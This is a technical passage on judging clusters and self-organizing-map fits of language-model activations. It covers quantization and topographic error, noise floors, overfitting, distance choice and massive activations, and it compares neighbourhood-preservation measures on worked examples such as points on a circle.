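| K | Circle | Gaussian line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.363 |
| 4 | 0.189 | 0.118 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 0.009 |

Quantization error is lower for the shapeless data at every K. Eight prototypes explain 96.5 percent of the variance of the Gaussian line, which has no clusters. A high share of variance explained is therefore not evidence of clusters, and it does not distinguish a ring from a heap. Real clusters would produce a sudden drop in error as K increases. For example, four very tight clusters, evenly spaced on the circle, have an error of 0.5 at K = 2 and almost zero at K = 4. Judging whether a drop is sudden enough requires a comparison with structureless data, which is the idea behind the gap statistic.

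The one-dimensional Gaussian has a lower error than the circle because it fills only one dimension. With three prototypes, a round two-dimensional Gaussian of the same total variance has an error of 0.463, compared with 0.316 for the circle. The two-dimensional figure comes from *The Optimal Three-Point Quantizer of the Standard Gaussian* (Gou and Long, 2026), which proves that the best three prototypes for a standard Gaussian in two or more dimensions form an equilateral triangle around its mean, unique apart from rotations and reflections. K-means can therefore find three prototypes at equal distances and exact 120-degree angles in data with no structure, so a regular arrangement is no better as evidence than a low error.

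Because k-means prototypes are averages, they lie inside the circle, at a distance from the centre of 0.637 with K = 2, 0.900 with K = 4 and 0.974 with K = 8. *Conditional Optimal Sets and the Quantization Coefficients for Some Uniform Distributions* (2024) works out the case where the prototypes are forced onto the circle. This constraint raises the error from 0.595 to 0.727 for K = 2, but only from 0.050 to 0.051 for K = 8. With few prototypes, the set with the lowest error visibly differs from the set that best traces the ring.

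### How noise hides the shape

Real activations vary in thousands of directions unrelated to the concept. Suppose the circle lies in two coordinates, and 4,000 other coordinates each hold independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. That is only a twentieth of the circle's radius, and a plot of the circle's two coordinates would show a clean ring. But the total variance of the noise is 4,000 × 0.05² = 10, ten times the variance of the ring.

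Prototypes in the plane of the ring cannot reduce this floor. Increasing K from 8 to 16 lowers the squared error from 10.050 to 10.013 and raises the share of variance explained from 8.6 to 9.0 percent. At K = 8, the error would be 10.000 for eight tight clusters and 10.035 for the Gaussian line. The difference between perfect clusters and no clusters is half a percent of the error, and an analyst with real activations does not know what floor to subtract.

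The noise also makes it harder to check that prototypes lie near the data. In this example, even a perfectly placed prototype is about 3.2 away from every activation it represents, more than three times the radius of the ring. The activations are typically even farther from each other, about 4.5, because averaging removes noise from the prototype but not from the points. In a space like this, a prototype normally has no activations nearby.

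Projecting the data onto a few directions first can remove most of the floor. Here PCA would find the plane easily, because each ring coordinate has 200 times the variance of a noise coordinate. PCA would fail if the ring were smaller or if an unrelated property had a larger spread. Projecting is also a choice of distance, because it gives every discarded direction a weight of zero.

### Error on new data

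With enough prototypes, an algorithm starts fitting the particular sample. Canas and colleagues give an extreme case, in which two points are drawn at random from a unit sphere in about a hundred dimensions. The two points are almost certainly close to perpendicular. With K = 1, the prototype is their midpoint, and the squared distance from each point to it is about 0.5. With K = 2, each point is its own prototype and the error is zero. A new random point is nearly perpendicular to both old ones, so adding the second prototype raises its squared error from about 1.5 to about 2.

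Canas and colleagues saw the same thing in simulations with a 19-dimensional sphere and with images of handwritten digits. With small training sets, the error on held-out data fell and then rose as K grew. With larger ones it only fell. Their bound on the held-out error has the two matching parts, up to constants and logarithms:

√(Kd/n) + K^(−2/d)

The first part of the formula is the error from estimating K prototypes from n points, and the second is the error from representing the data with only K prototypes. Nobody knows whether the bound on the first part is tight, so the formula is better as an explanation than as a way to calculate K.

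For the noisy ring a direct calculation is possible. Assume that the algorithm cuts the ring into K equal arcs, so that each prototype is the mean of about n/K training activations. Those activations helped to set the mean, and their noise error is 10(1 − K/n). New activations did not, and theirs is 10(1 + K/n). The held-out error is then approximately

1 − (sin(π/K) / (π/K))² + 10(1 + K/n)

By this formula, held-out error is lowest at K = 9 with 1,000 training activations and at K = 19 with 10,000. In general, the best K grows with the cube root of the number of training activations. The ring has no clusters however many activations there are, so the best K is not a count of anything in the network. Choosing K by held-out error is still sensible for approximating the data, and Canas and colleagues show that it works nearly as well as knowing the dimension in advance. Real k-means overfits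 sooner than the formula implies, because it also fits the assignments to the noise.

SOM users face the same problem. Troka, Szepietowska and Lubowiecka (2023), in *Self-organising maps in the analysis of strains of human abdominal wall*, warn that quantization error and topographic error both look best when a map has overfitted, for example when it has as many units as data points. They sized their own maps with a common rule of thumb, 5√M units for M data points. For fewer than 25 points, this rule gives more units than points. A map of the seven weekday means would get 13 units and could have a quantization error of zero.

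Very large data sets can postpone the problem. Amos increased the number of units from 1,024 to 1,048,576, and held-out error fell at every step, from 0.524 to 0.344. Even the largest map had about 26 training articles per unit. But the share of units that were not the nearest unit to any article rose from 9.4 to 20 percent. These unused units do not raise the error, so they have to be counted separately. In a SOM they may be informative, because grid neighbours can pull a unit into a gap between groups of data. In k-means they more often result from a bad starting position.

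As another check, De Bodt and colleagues suggest drawing new samples from the data with replacement, retraining the map on each, and comparing the errors. They report the standard deviation of the error as a percentage of its mean. A small value shows that the error is stable, but not that the prototypes are. On the evenly filled circle, turning all the prototypes by the same angle leaves the error unchanged, so retraining could put them somewhere new every time without affecting this measure.

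### Reading a dimension from the slope

Since E falls as K^(−2/d), a plot of log E against log K should be a straight line with slope −2/d, or −1/d if the mean distance is plotted instead. The slope therefore gives a rough estimate of the dimension d, which would help distinguish a curve from a surface.

On the clean circle, the slope from K = 8 to K = 16 correctly gives a dimension of about 1 (d = 1.01). The slope from K = 2 to K = 4 gives 1.21, because so few prototypes are still far from the large-K limit. On the noisy ring, the error falls only from 10.050 to 10.013 between K = 8 and K = 16, and the same calculation gives a dimension of about 370. This describes neither the shape nor the noise, because the estimate mixes the two.

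Amos's maps can be used to estimate dimension, though Amos does not use them this way. Across the five maps, which range from 1,024 to 262,144 units, the error under cosine distance fell as K^(−0.0597). Because cosine distance behaves like a squared distance, this implies a dimension of about 33. The mean Euclidean distances for the same maps imply about 50. The estimate also depends on the range of K. When the fit uses two straight pieces, the slope is steeper for the larger maps, and the implied dimension drops from about 38 to about 30. The articles were the same in every calculation, so these differences come from the choice of distance and the range of K. When noise is low, such an estimate can distinguish a shape with a few dimensions from one with dozens, but it is worth quoting only with the distance stated and with results for several ranges of K.

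### Euclidean distance or cosine

All the errors above depend on how distance is measured. The usual alternative to Euclidean distance is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors of length 1 the two are equivalent, because |x − m|² = 2(1 − cos). Otherwise they can disagree, since cosine distance ignores length and depends on where the origin is.

Cosine similarity depends on the location of the origin. If the clean ring is lifted to height 10 along a third coordinate, Euclidean distances within it do not change, but all its points now lie in roughly the same direction from the origin. Even opposite points have a cosine of 99/101 ≈ 0.98. Subtracting the mean of the data changes that cosine to −1. Any report of a cosine should therefore state whether a mean was subtracted, and which one.

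The way the network works gives a partial argument for cosine. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design of current language models, in which each block first rescales an activation h with D coordinates to √D · h/|h|, so the block receives only the direction of h. But the block's weights then amplify some coordinates and suppress others, so equal angles do not have equal effects. Length also still matters when the block adds its output to the original activation, because the same addition turns a short vector further than a long one.

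The scale of individual coordinates can matter more than the choice between these two distances. For example, if the prototypes are A = (4, 1) and B = (6, 0), and we divide the first coordinate of every prototype and data point by 10, the squared distances from four data points to the prototypes change as follows.

| Point | To A | To B | To A, rescaled | To B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 5 | 16 | 1.04 | 0.16 |
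| (3, 0) | 2 | 9 | 1.01 | 0.09 |
| (7, 1) | 9 | 2 | 0.09 | 1.01 |
| (8, 1) | 16 | 5 | 0.16 | 1.04 |

Rescaling changes which prototype is nearest to every point, because the nearest prototype depends on the first coordinate before rescaling and on the second afterwards. The mean squared error drops from 3.5 to 0.125, but these values can't be compared because the unit has changed. The share of variance explained also rises, from 48 to 60 percent, although only the scaling has changed. Errors from different scalings are therefore not comparable, even as percentages. Amos excluded an older program's errors from the comparison for this reason, since the program rescales its prototypes to length 1 in every round of training.

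### A few very large coordinates

This problem is common in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each of 768 coordinates contributes to the cosine between random pairs of tokens. In the later layers of the language models BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, one to five coordinates dominated the cosine. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99 percent of the average cosine.

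A large coordinate can distort comparisons between points in two ways. If it has nearly the same value for every token, it acts like the height of the lifted ring, pushing all cosines towards 1 while leaving Euclidean distances alone. If it varies widely, it largely determines which points are close under both distances. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for the second effect by removing the largest coordinate and comparing the cosines before and after. The new cosines accounted for only 3 percent of the variance of the old ones in the last layer of XLNet, and 5 percent in the second-to-last layer of BERT. Euclidean distance was also sensitive to such coordinates. Yet these coordinates did not dominate the models' behaviour, since setting them to zero did not change predictions in proportion to their effect on the distances.

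Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described a more extreme case in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median magnitude was 0.2. Such large values appeared only in two fixed coordinates, at the first token of a text and at the first full stop or line break. Setting four of them to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text, but setting them to their average made no measurable difference. The model depends on these values even though they are nearly constant and carry almost no information about the input.

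This can make prototypes seriously misleading. Suppose a researcher pools all the tokens of texts that are 1,000 tokens long, and ordinary tokens have a variance of 1,000 around their own mean. The squares of the two largest values in each first token add up to about 9.3 million. K-means with K = 2 would then put one prototype on the first tokens and one on everything else, and explain about 90 percent of the variance, which would look like a very successful clustering.

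Newer models still have these values. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, call them pervasive and trace their appearance at a token to a single coordinate in the input of one block. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) locates them in three fixed coordinates in each of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. In Llama and Qwen models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early blocks add them, the middle layers carry them, and late blocks cancel them. A jump in quantization error between layers may therefore come from these values rather than from a concept. Once they are present, an affected token's activation points in nearly the same direction whatever the text, as *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) shows for Qwen3-4B. The cosine distance between any two such tokens is therefore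 small.

Leaving out the first token is not always enough. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) distinguishes extreme single values from coordinates that are moderately large across tokens, and these coordinates remain large whichever tokens a researcher keeps. A large coordinate can also dominate a direction. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-of-means direction for negation in each of four languages. In Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, one coordinate carried 84 to 93 percent of the squared length of these directions. The average cosine between languages was 0.96 in both models, which would suggest that negation has almost the same direction in every language. When that coordinate was set to zero, the averages fell to 0.64 and 0.67.

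In the smaller Gemma-3-1B, the dominant coordinate differed between languages, and removing it raised the average cosine from 0.54 to 0.64. Two Qwen models and one Llama model had no comparable coordinate in their directions, and their averages were 0.66 to 0.68 with or without the correction. The averages for all six models ranged from 0.54 to 0.97 before the correction and from 0.64 to 0.68 after it. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated their interventions on the Gemma models with the coordinate removed from the direction, the success rate changed by less than one percentage point on average. For these directions, the corrected cosine therefore better describes what affects the output.

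### Rescaling can erase the shape too

The usual remedy is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that after this step, cosine similarities agreed better with people's judgements of word similarity. Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates, so the data have the same variance in every direction.

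Both methods scale up coordinates with a small spread, but some of those coordinates hold only noise. Rescaling can therefore reveal geometry hidden by one high-variance coordinate, but it can also hide geometry when there are thousands of low-variance noise coordinates. In the noisy ring, the two ring coordinates have 9 percent of the variance. Standardizing gives each of the 4,002 coordinates a variance of 1, which reduces the ring's share to 0.05 percent. Eight perfect prototypes would then explain less than 0.05 percent of the variance.

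Whitening fails worse when data are scarce. If there are no more activations than coordinates, and subtracting the mean creates the only exact linear dependence among them, whitening with their own covariance makes all the activations equally far apart. Any two such data sets of the same size then have identical geometry. A few hundred prompts in a space of several thousand dimensions are well within this range, so whitening needs either a covariance from a much larger collection of text or a limit on how much it amplifies weak directions. Equal distances are an extreme case related to hubness, another distortion of nearest neighbours in high dimensions.

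Sometimes the choice of distance makes little difference. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) first measured the distance between two emotions by how well a classifier could separate them, then repeated the analysis with cosine distance between the emotions' mean activations, and the main findings held. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) got almost identical results from cosine distance, Euclidean distance and a distance based on ranks, which extreme values barely affect. That work used token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Large coordinates usually have less influence there, as Timkey and van Schijndel also found, and massive activations have not yet appeared. The agreement is reassuring for embeddings, but researchers studying middle layers, where most work on concepts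 takes place, have to repeat the comparison on their own activations, with and without the largest coordinates.

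## Neighbourhood measures on the grid of a self-organizing map

The choice of distance determines which prototype is nearest to an activation, but not how the prototypes relate to each other. The grid of a SOM relates them by linking some and not others, and anyone who looks at the map will take linked prototypes to be similar.

We cannot check these links with quantization error, because it does not depend on how the prototypes are linked. Suppose the data are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and k-means places eight evenly spaced prototypes just inside it. Their mean squared error is 0.050, whether we attach them to a closed ring of eight nodes in order around the circle, to an open chain in the same order, or to a chain in random order.

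### Topographic error

The most common check is the topographic error, which goes back to Kiviluoto (1996), in *Topology preservation in self-organizing maps*. For every activation, find the nearest and the second-nearest prototype, and look up whether their nodes are neighbours on the grid:

TE = (number of activations whose two nearest prototypes are not grid neighbours) / N

On the circle, the two prototypes nearest to any point are always next to each other. The ring grid links all eight such pairs, so its topographic error is 0. The open chain has no link between prototypes 8 and 1, and one eighth of the circle lies closest to those two, so its error is 12.5 percent. The chain links 7 of the 28 possible pairs of nodes, so if we shuffle the prototypes over its nodes, the error is 75 percent on average.

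By the same argument, the chance level for any grid and any data is the share of node pairs that the grid does not link. A 4×4 square grid with four-way adjacency links 24 of 120 pairs, so chance is 80 percent. If diagonal neighbours also count, the grid links 42 pairs and chance falls to 65 percent. With four-way adjacency, chance is 96 percent on a 10×10 grid and 33 percent on a 2×2 grid. A topographic error of 50 percent is therefore worse than chance on the 2×2 grid but far better than chance on the 10×10 grid.

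Small grids also make the score coarse. On the circle with eight prototypes, the error can only be a multiple of 12.5 percent. An error of 12.5 percent can still be meaningful, because only 16 of the 40,320 possible orders along the chain (one in 2,520) have an error that low. With four prototypes on a 2×2 grid, however, a third of random assignments have zero error.

Noise affects topographic error much less than it affects quantization error. In the noisy ring of the previous section, 4,000 irrelevant coordinates raised the squared error from 0.05 to about 10. These coordinates add almost the same amount to an activation's distance to every prototype, so they hardly affect which two prototypes are nearest. The topographic error of the ring grid stays practically zero as long as each prototype is the average of about a hundred activations.

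The topographic error's main weakness is that it ignores how far apart on the grid the two nearest prototypes are. Reversing the second half of the chain gives the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 6, 5. Prototypes 4 and 8 are then neighbours on the grid although they lie on opposite sides of the circle, and the topographic error is 25 percent. If we instead swap only two neighbours in the original chain, giving 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, the error is 37.5 percent. The swap is the less serious fault, but it has a higher error because it breaks more neighbouring pairs. Doherty, Adams and Davey make this objection to all measures that consider only immediate neighbours in *Topological Correlation*.

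Another limitation of the score is that it detects neighbours in the data that the grid separates, but not grid neighbours that are far apart in the data. For example, we can attach 16 prototypes arranged around a circle to a 4×4 sheet by laying the circle along a closed path that visits every node and moves only between grid neighbours. Every neighbouring pair on the circle then has a link, so the topographic error is zero. The sheet's other eight links join prototypes three to seven places apart around the circle, but they do not affect the score, so a perfect score is no evidence that the concept forms a sheet.

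A low topographic error is also not evidence that the data have a shape. On the one-dimensional Gaussian from the previous section, an ordered chain always has a topographic error of zero, because the two prototypes nearest to any point on a line are next to each other. The Gaussian, which is shapeless, again has a lower error than the circle, which an open chain cannot cover without a break.

### How far apart are the separated neighbours?

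Villmann, Der and colleagues (1994), in *Topology Preservation in Self-Organizing Feature Maps*, proposed a measure that keeps the distances. It starts from receptive fields, where the receptive field of a node is the set of activations nearest to its prototype. Two nodes are neighbours in the data if their receptive fields touch. For each distance k, the topographic function counts the nodes whose receptive fields touch that of node c although they are more than k steps from c on the grid, and adds up the counts:

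TF(k) = Σ_c (number of nodes c′ with touching receptive fields and grid distance above k)

The result is a curve instead of a single number. Its height shows how many neighbours the grid separates, and the k at which it reaches zero shows how far apart they are on the grid. In the open chain in the right order, only the pair 8 and 1 is separated. It counts once from each side, and its nodes are seven steps apart, so TF(k) is 2 for k from 1 to 6 and then 0. For the chain with its second half reversed, TF(k) is 4 for k from 1 to 3 and then 0. In the fuller version that Doherty and colleagues plot, negative values of k cover the opposite error, where grid neighbours have receptive fields that are far apart. That half of the curve would show the error in the circle laid on a sheet.

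In activation space, it is hard to decide which receptive fields touch. The full regions of space nearest to each prototype are no use for this, because with more dimensions than prototypes they normally all meet at a point, so every pair counts as neighbours. Forest and colleagues describe the practical solution of linking two nodes whenever their prototypes are the nearest and second-nearest to the same activation. This uses the same information as topographic error but records each pair.

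Each activation supplies only one link, so the method needs many activations per prototype. Ultsch and Herrmann (2005), in *The Architecture of Emergent Self-Organizing Maps to Reduce Projection Errors*, say that the topographic function works only if the data are dense compared with the prototypes. A 4×4 grid has 120 possible pairs of prototypes, so with 200 prompts, a real border may get no link if few activations fall near it. A single stray activation can also create a link that counts as much as one supported by fifty. Zhang and Merényi (2006) developed a weighted version and found that it gave more detail on real data. *Exploiting Data Topology in Visualization and Clustering Self-Organizing Maps* draws the weighted links over the grid, so that an analyst can see where the violations are. For a map of 16 nodes, I expect such a drawing to be more useful than any single number.

 

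To compare maps of different sizes, Forest and colleagues divide the function by K(K − 3^p), where p is the number of dimensions of the grid. For a two-dimensional grid, the divisor is K(K − 9), which is zero for a 3×3 map.

The combined error turns the same idea into one number by measuring the detour in activation space. Start at an activation x, go to its nearest prototype, then travel from prototype to prototype along the links of the grid until you reach the second-nearest one:

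CE(x) = |x − m_b1| + shortest path from m_b1 to m_b2 along the grid

Here b1 and b2 are the nodes of the nearest and second-nearest prototypes, and the score is the average over all activations. The path is a single short step if b1 and b2 are grid neighbours, and long if the grid separates them. Forest and colleagues describe the combined error as a sum of distances, but their formula squares each step, so one long jump adds more to the error than several short steps of the same total length. The two versions can rank maps differently. With plain distances, swapping two neighbours on the chain is worse than reversing half of it (2.00 against 1.80), while with squares both maps score 1.83.

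### Correlating distances

Another family of measures uses all pairs of points. The C measure multiplies the distance between two activations by the distance between their nodes on the grid and adds up the products:

C = Σ_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j) δ(b_i, b_j)

A high value of C means that large distances in the data go with large distances on the grid. *Optimizing Cortical Mappings* reports that if some map preserves the order of all the similarities, maximizing C will find it. The raw value is hard to interpret because it doubles when all activations become twice as long and grows with the number of activations and the length of the grid. A correlation between the two sets of distances removes these effects. The topological correlation of Doherty and colleagues compares the number of steps along the grid with the number of steps along the links between touching receptive fields. A perfect map scores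 1, and shuffled maps average 0.

The table shows three of these measures for the same eight prototypes. It also includes a chain that zigzags across the circle in the order 1, 2, 8, 3, 7, 4, 6, 5, like a flattened ring. The combined error uses plain distances.

| Map of the circle | Topographic error | Neighbours separated by the grid | Combined error | Topological correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
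| Ring, in order | 0% | none | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Chain, in order | 12.5% | one pair, 7 steps | 1.50 | 0.48 |
| Chain, second half reversed | 25% | two pairs, 4 steps | 1.80 | 0.48 |
| Chain, two neighbours swapped | 37.5% | two pairs, 2 steps; one pair, 7 steps | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Chain, zigzag | 75% | six pairs, 2 steps | 2.65 | 0.48 |
| Chain, shuffled (average) | 75% | six pairs, 2 to 7 steps | 4.34 | 0 |

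The zigzag has no better topographic error than a random order, but its topological correlation equals that of the chain in the right order, which is the highest any order of the chain can reach. Both results are reasonable because the zigzag separates six of the eight neighbouring pairs, but never by more than two steps, so it loses the fine order and keeps the coarse one. The correlations are equal because cutting the chain at any link leaves two unbroken arcs of the circle in all three maps that score 0.48, and the sum of products depends only on those cuts. Topographic error is better for checking whether Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, while the correlation is better for checking whether broad regions of the map correspond to broad regions of the data.

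The Kruskal–Shepard error compares distances directly instead of correlating them. It scales the data distances and the grid distances to run from 0 to 1 and averages the squared differences between them. In the formula that Forest and colleagues give, the data distances are squared and the grid distances are not, so even a perfect map has some error. Eight evenly spaced points on a straight line, mapped in order onto a chain, have an error of 0.037, while eight points around a circle, mapped in order onto a ring, have an error of 0.006. Both maps are perfect, so the error cannot be used to choose between a line and a ring.

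Noise raises the error of a correctly ordered ring roughly tenfold. In the noisy ring, squared distances between activations run from about 20 to 24, so even the closest pairs are near the top of the range after scaling. Noise affects a correlation less, because adding a constant such as 20 to every squared distance does not change the correlation.

Squared distances can also create shapes that aren't in the data. In *Artefactual Structure from Least Squares Multidimensional Scaling*, Hughes and Lowe studied methods that place points in a plot so that the distances between them match those in the data. When the methods matched squared distances, structureless high-dimensional data appeared as a ring. This result is about making plots, not scoring a SOM, but anyone who finds a ring of concepts in such a plot should repeat it with unsquared distances.

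### The topographic product

The topographic product needs no activations at all, only the prototypes and the grid. Bauer, Pawelzik and Geisel, in *A Topographic Product for the Optimization of Self-Organizing Feature Maps*, took it from the study of chaotic systems and used it to choose the dimension of the grid. For each node j, rank the other nodes twice, once by distance on the grid and once by the distance between prototypes. Then compare the k-th entries of the two rankings:

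Q₁(j,k) = (distance from prototype j to that of its k-th grid neighbour) / (distance from prototype j to its k-th nearest prototype)

Q₂(j,k) = (grid distance from j to its k-th grid neighbour) / (grid distance from j to the node of its k-th nearest prototype)

If the two rankings agree, both ratios are 1. The next step multiplies the ratios for the first k neighbours and takes a root, and the final score P averages the logarithm over all nodes and all k:

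P₃(j,k) = [Q₁(j,1) Q₂(j,1) ⋯ Q₁(j,k) Q₂(j,k)]^(1/(2k))

P = average of log P₃(j,k)

A negative P suggests that the grid has too few dimensions, a positive P that it has too many, and a P near zero that the dimension is about right. Combining Q₁ with Q₂ makes the score symmetric between the grid and the data. Multiplying the ratios over the first k neighbours largely cancels the effect of uneven spacing. Bauer and Pawelzik emphasize this property in *Quantifying the neighborhood preservation of self-organizing feature maps* (1992). It matters because a SOM puts more prototypes where the data are dense.

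Bauer and colleagues tested the topographic product, P, on data in a square, spread evenly in one direction and in a bell curve in the other. With about 256 nodes, P was −0.044 for a single chain, 0.001 for a 43×6 grid and 0.027 for a 16×16 grid. The 43×6 map also looked the most regular in plots. They then used recordings of spoken German digits with 19 acoustic features. For a single speaker, P was −0.156, −0.028, 0.019 and 0.037 for grids of one to four dimensions, so it was closest to zero with three. In a separate experiment on the same recordings, a speech recognizer was right 79.5 percent of the time with a three-dimensional map and 72.5 percent with a two-dimensional one. This agrees with the result from P, although a better recognition rate is stronger evidence that the map is useful than that it has the data's true dimension.

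The size of P is hard to interpret without a baseline. On the circle, many prototypes are equally far from a given one, so the rankings contain ties. Yarrow, Razak and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting and Quantifying Topography in Neural Maps*, average over random ways of breaking the ties. With this averaging, P is 0 for the ring in order and −0.032 for the chain in order. But P averages only −0.045 for a ring in random order and −0.086 for a chain in random order. If we went only by the sign of P, a thoroughly scrambled ring would look like a grid with slightly too few dimensions. Positive and negative terms can also cancel, so Yarrow and colleagues take absolute values before the final average.

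A more basic problem is that the product cannot distinguish a curved shape from a badly folded map. If we remove all the data between prototypes 8 and 1 but leave the prototypes and the chain as they are, the circle becomes a C. The chain then follows the data perfectly, and its topographic error drops from 12.5 percent to zero. But P is still −0.032, because neither the prototypes nor the grid has changed. Prototypes 8 and 1 are close together in a straight line but far apart along the C, and we cannot tell which distance is right without the activations.

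Forest and colleagues therefore restrict the product to flat data. This is a serious limitation for concepts such as years, whose activations lie on a strongly curved line. Earlier assessments were more favourable. Villmann, Seiffert and Wismüller (2004), in *Theory and Applications of Neural Maps*, thought the product and its variants seemed to be the best tools available, even though they do not follow from the exact definition of a neighbourhood-preserving map. Herrmann, Bauer and Villmann (1997), in *Measuring topology preservation in maps of real-world data*, found that the measures of the time were adequate but imperfect for choosing the grid dimension.

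### How wide the neighbourhood has to be

A bad score can result from the training settings instead of the data. Only the neighbourhood function orders a SOM during training, so its width matters. Many programs use a Gaussian with width σ, measured in grid steps:

h = exp(−d²/(2σ²))

An adjacent node has a weight of 0.61 when σ = 1, but only exp(−5.56), or about 0.004, when σ = 0.3. At σ = 0.3, if the best-matching prototype moves halfway to a data point, its neighbours move 0.2 percent of the way, and nodes two steps away effectively do not move. At the end of such a run, a node with four neighbours gets only about 1.5 percent of its position from the data matched to them. The result is close to k-means, and the grid is little more than a way to number the prototypes.

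A researcher who starts a 4×4 map from random positions and trains it with σ = 0.3 throughout should therefore expect a topographic error close to the chance level of 80 percent, however orderly the concept is. The map's quantization error would still be very low. Starting from prototypes already in order, for example along the main directions of variation, would give a much lower topographic error, but most of the order would come from the starting positions. Villmann, Seiffert and Wismüller note that maps with short-range neighbourhoods can become unstable after an ordered start, so even that order may not last.

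The neighbourhood width alone is not enough to repeat a run, because the formula varies. Forest and colleagues use a version with T instead of σ and no factor of 2. With T = 0.3, it gives an adjacent node a weight of only 0.000015. A useful description includes the formula, the starting and final widths, and the starting positions.

The size of the grid also matters. Ultsch and Herrmann regard maps with up to about 20 nodes, one for each expected cluster, as a variant of k-means. In their view, studying structure requires a map with thousands of nodes, and they used about 4,100 in their own experiments. Few collections of prompts are large enough for a map of that size.

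### Grids of the wrong dimension, and gaps in the data

Some violations are unavoidable when the map's grid and the data have different dimensions. If the activations fill a square and 16 prototypes form a regular 4×4 lattice on it, the lattice has 24 pairs of neighbours. A map whose grid is a chain of 16 nodes has only 15 links, so at least nine of those pairs are not linked, however the map is trained. For larger square lattices, the minimum share of unlinked pairs approaches one half. A two-dimensional grid fitted to activations on a circle has the reverse problem, because it links prototypes that are not neighbours on the circle.

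Real data can also have different dimensions in different places. Doherty and colleagues made a test set of 1,080 points that runs from a filled rectangle into a thin wave and then into a noisy ellipse. A 7×7 SOM had a topological correlation of 0.50. Growing neural gas, a related method that creates its own links, reached 1.0 with at most 49 nodes. The comparison slightly favours growing neural gas, because it links the two prototypes nearest to each data point, and the measure uses the same rule to define the correct links. But it still shows how much of the SOM's error came from its fixed grid.

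Gaps between clusters can make a correctly ordered map score badly on some measures. Take a chain of six prototypes on a line, with 1, 2 and 3 in one tight cluster and 4, 5 and 6 in another far away. The order is perfect, but the grid neighbours of node 3 are 2 and 4, while its two nearest prototypes are 2 and 1. Ultsch and Herrmann point out that most measures count such mismatches as errors of the map. Topographic error is unaffected in this example because it only compares the two prototypes nearest to each activation, but the gap does affect the topographic product and measures based on distances. If the weekdays form seven tight clusters and a researcher uses several prototypes for each, a poor topographic product may just reflect the gaps.

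### What happens when researchers compare the measures

The measures tend to agree when maps differ only in how disordered they are. Forest and colleagues trained three maps, each with a different degree of disorder, on data that evenly filled a square. Topographic error, combined error and Kruskal–Shepard error all rose with disorder, and the C measure fell.

The measures stop agreeing when no available map can preserve every neighbourhood. *Objective Functions for Topography* looked at the simplest such problem, mapping a square to a line, and optimized the map separately for each of several measures. The best maps differed greatly, and only a few measures produced maps that matched common intuitions about what a good map looks like. Goodhill and Sejnowski (1997), in *A Unifying Objective Function for Topographic Mappings*, showed that several of these measures are special cases of one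 formula, which multiplies the closeness of each pair of points in one space by their closeness in the other and sums the products. These measures therefore differ in how they define closeness.

The 4×4 lattice is enough to show the effect. One chain could alternate direction, running left to right along the first row and right to left along the next. Another could run left to right along every row.

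| Property of the chain | Snake | Text order |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the path through the square | 15 | 21.5 |
| Neighbouring pairs without a link | 9 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Largest chain distance between neighbours | 7 | 4 |
| Sum of chain distances between neighbours | 60 | 60 |

The snake is better on the first two rows, the text order is better on the third, and they tie on the last. No amount of data could show which map is better, because that depends on what a map should preserve.

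The stripe example of Forest and colleagues shows the same problem in a form closer to practice. They fitted three chains to points in a long, narrow rectangle. One chain winds from side to side and gets close to all the points, so it has the lowest quantization error but a high topographic error. A straight chain down the middle has the lowest topographic error but a high quantization error. The third chain is a compromise. Forest and colleagues conclude that only the combined error identifies the best map. However, they describe this map as the compromise in their text and as the straight line in the caption of their plot.

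That uncertainty is hard to avoid, because the combined error gives equal weight to distance to the nearest prototype and path length along the grid, and nothing in the data justifies this weighting. The straight chain describes the shape best if the width of the stripe is noise, but if the width is a second property of the concept, every chain is wrong and the map should be a sheet.

Yarrow and colleagues compared how well seven measures detect weak order in brain maps, where nearby neurons often respond to similar stimuli. They simulated three kinds of map: a smooth gradient, a winding pattern like those in the visual cortex, and patches of similar neurons with no order among the patches. They sampled each map at scattered points, added noise, and measured how many points each measure needed to detect order 80 percent of the time. To test whether a score was significant, they shuffled the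 neurons' preferred stimuli many times and counted how often a shuffled map scored as well as the original.

No measure was best in every case. For the smooth gradient, topological correlation needed the fewest points under heavy noise, and the ordinary correlation of distances needed the fewest when the signal was strong. The topographic product needed 1.6 to 4 times as many points as the best measure. For fine-grained winding patterns and patches, however, the two most sensitive measures were the topographic product and path length, the distance in stimulus space between neighbouring neurons. Wiring length, the distance between neurons with neighbouring preferences, was the least useful overall. In recordings from 211 neurons of eight bats, 70 percent of the tests with path length showed significant order, compared with 37.5 percent of those with wiring length.

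These results support using at least two measures, one for fine order and one for coarse. A significant score implies little about shape, since the patches had no large-scale order and still passed the tests. Yarrow and colleagues say they could not determine which form the bats' maps had.

Shuffling is an even weaker test for a SOM, because training arranges the SOM so that grid neighbours are similar, whereas the positions of neurons in a bat's brain are measurements. With a wide enough neighbourhood, training will order a chain even on the shapeless Gaussian line, and the result will easily beat its shuffled copies. Passing the test shows only that the training worked. To learn about the activations, a researcher has to compare the score with that of a SOM trained with the same settings on data that lack the structure in question.

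## Neighbourhood measures from manifold learning

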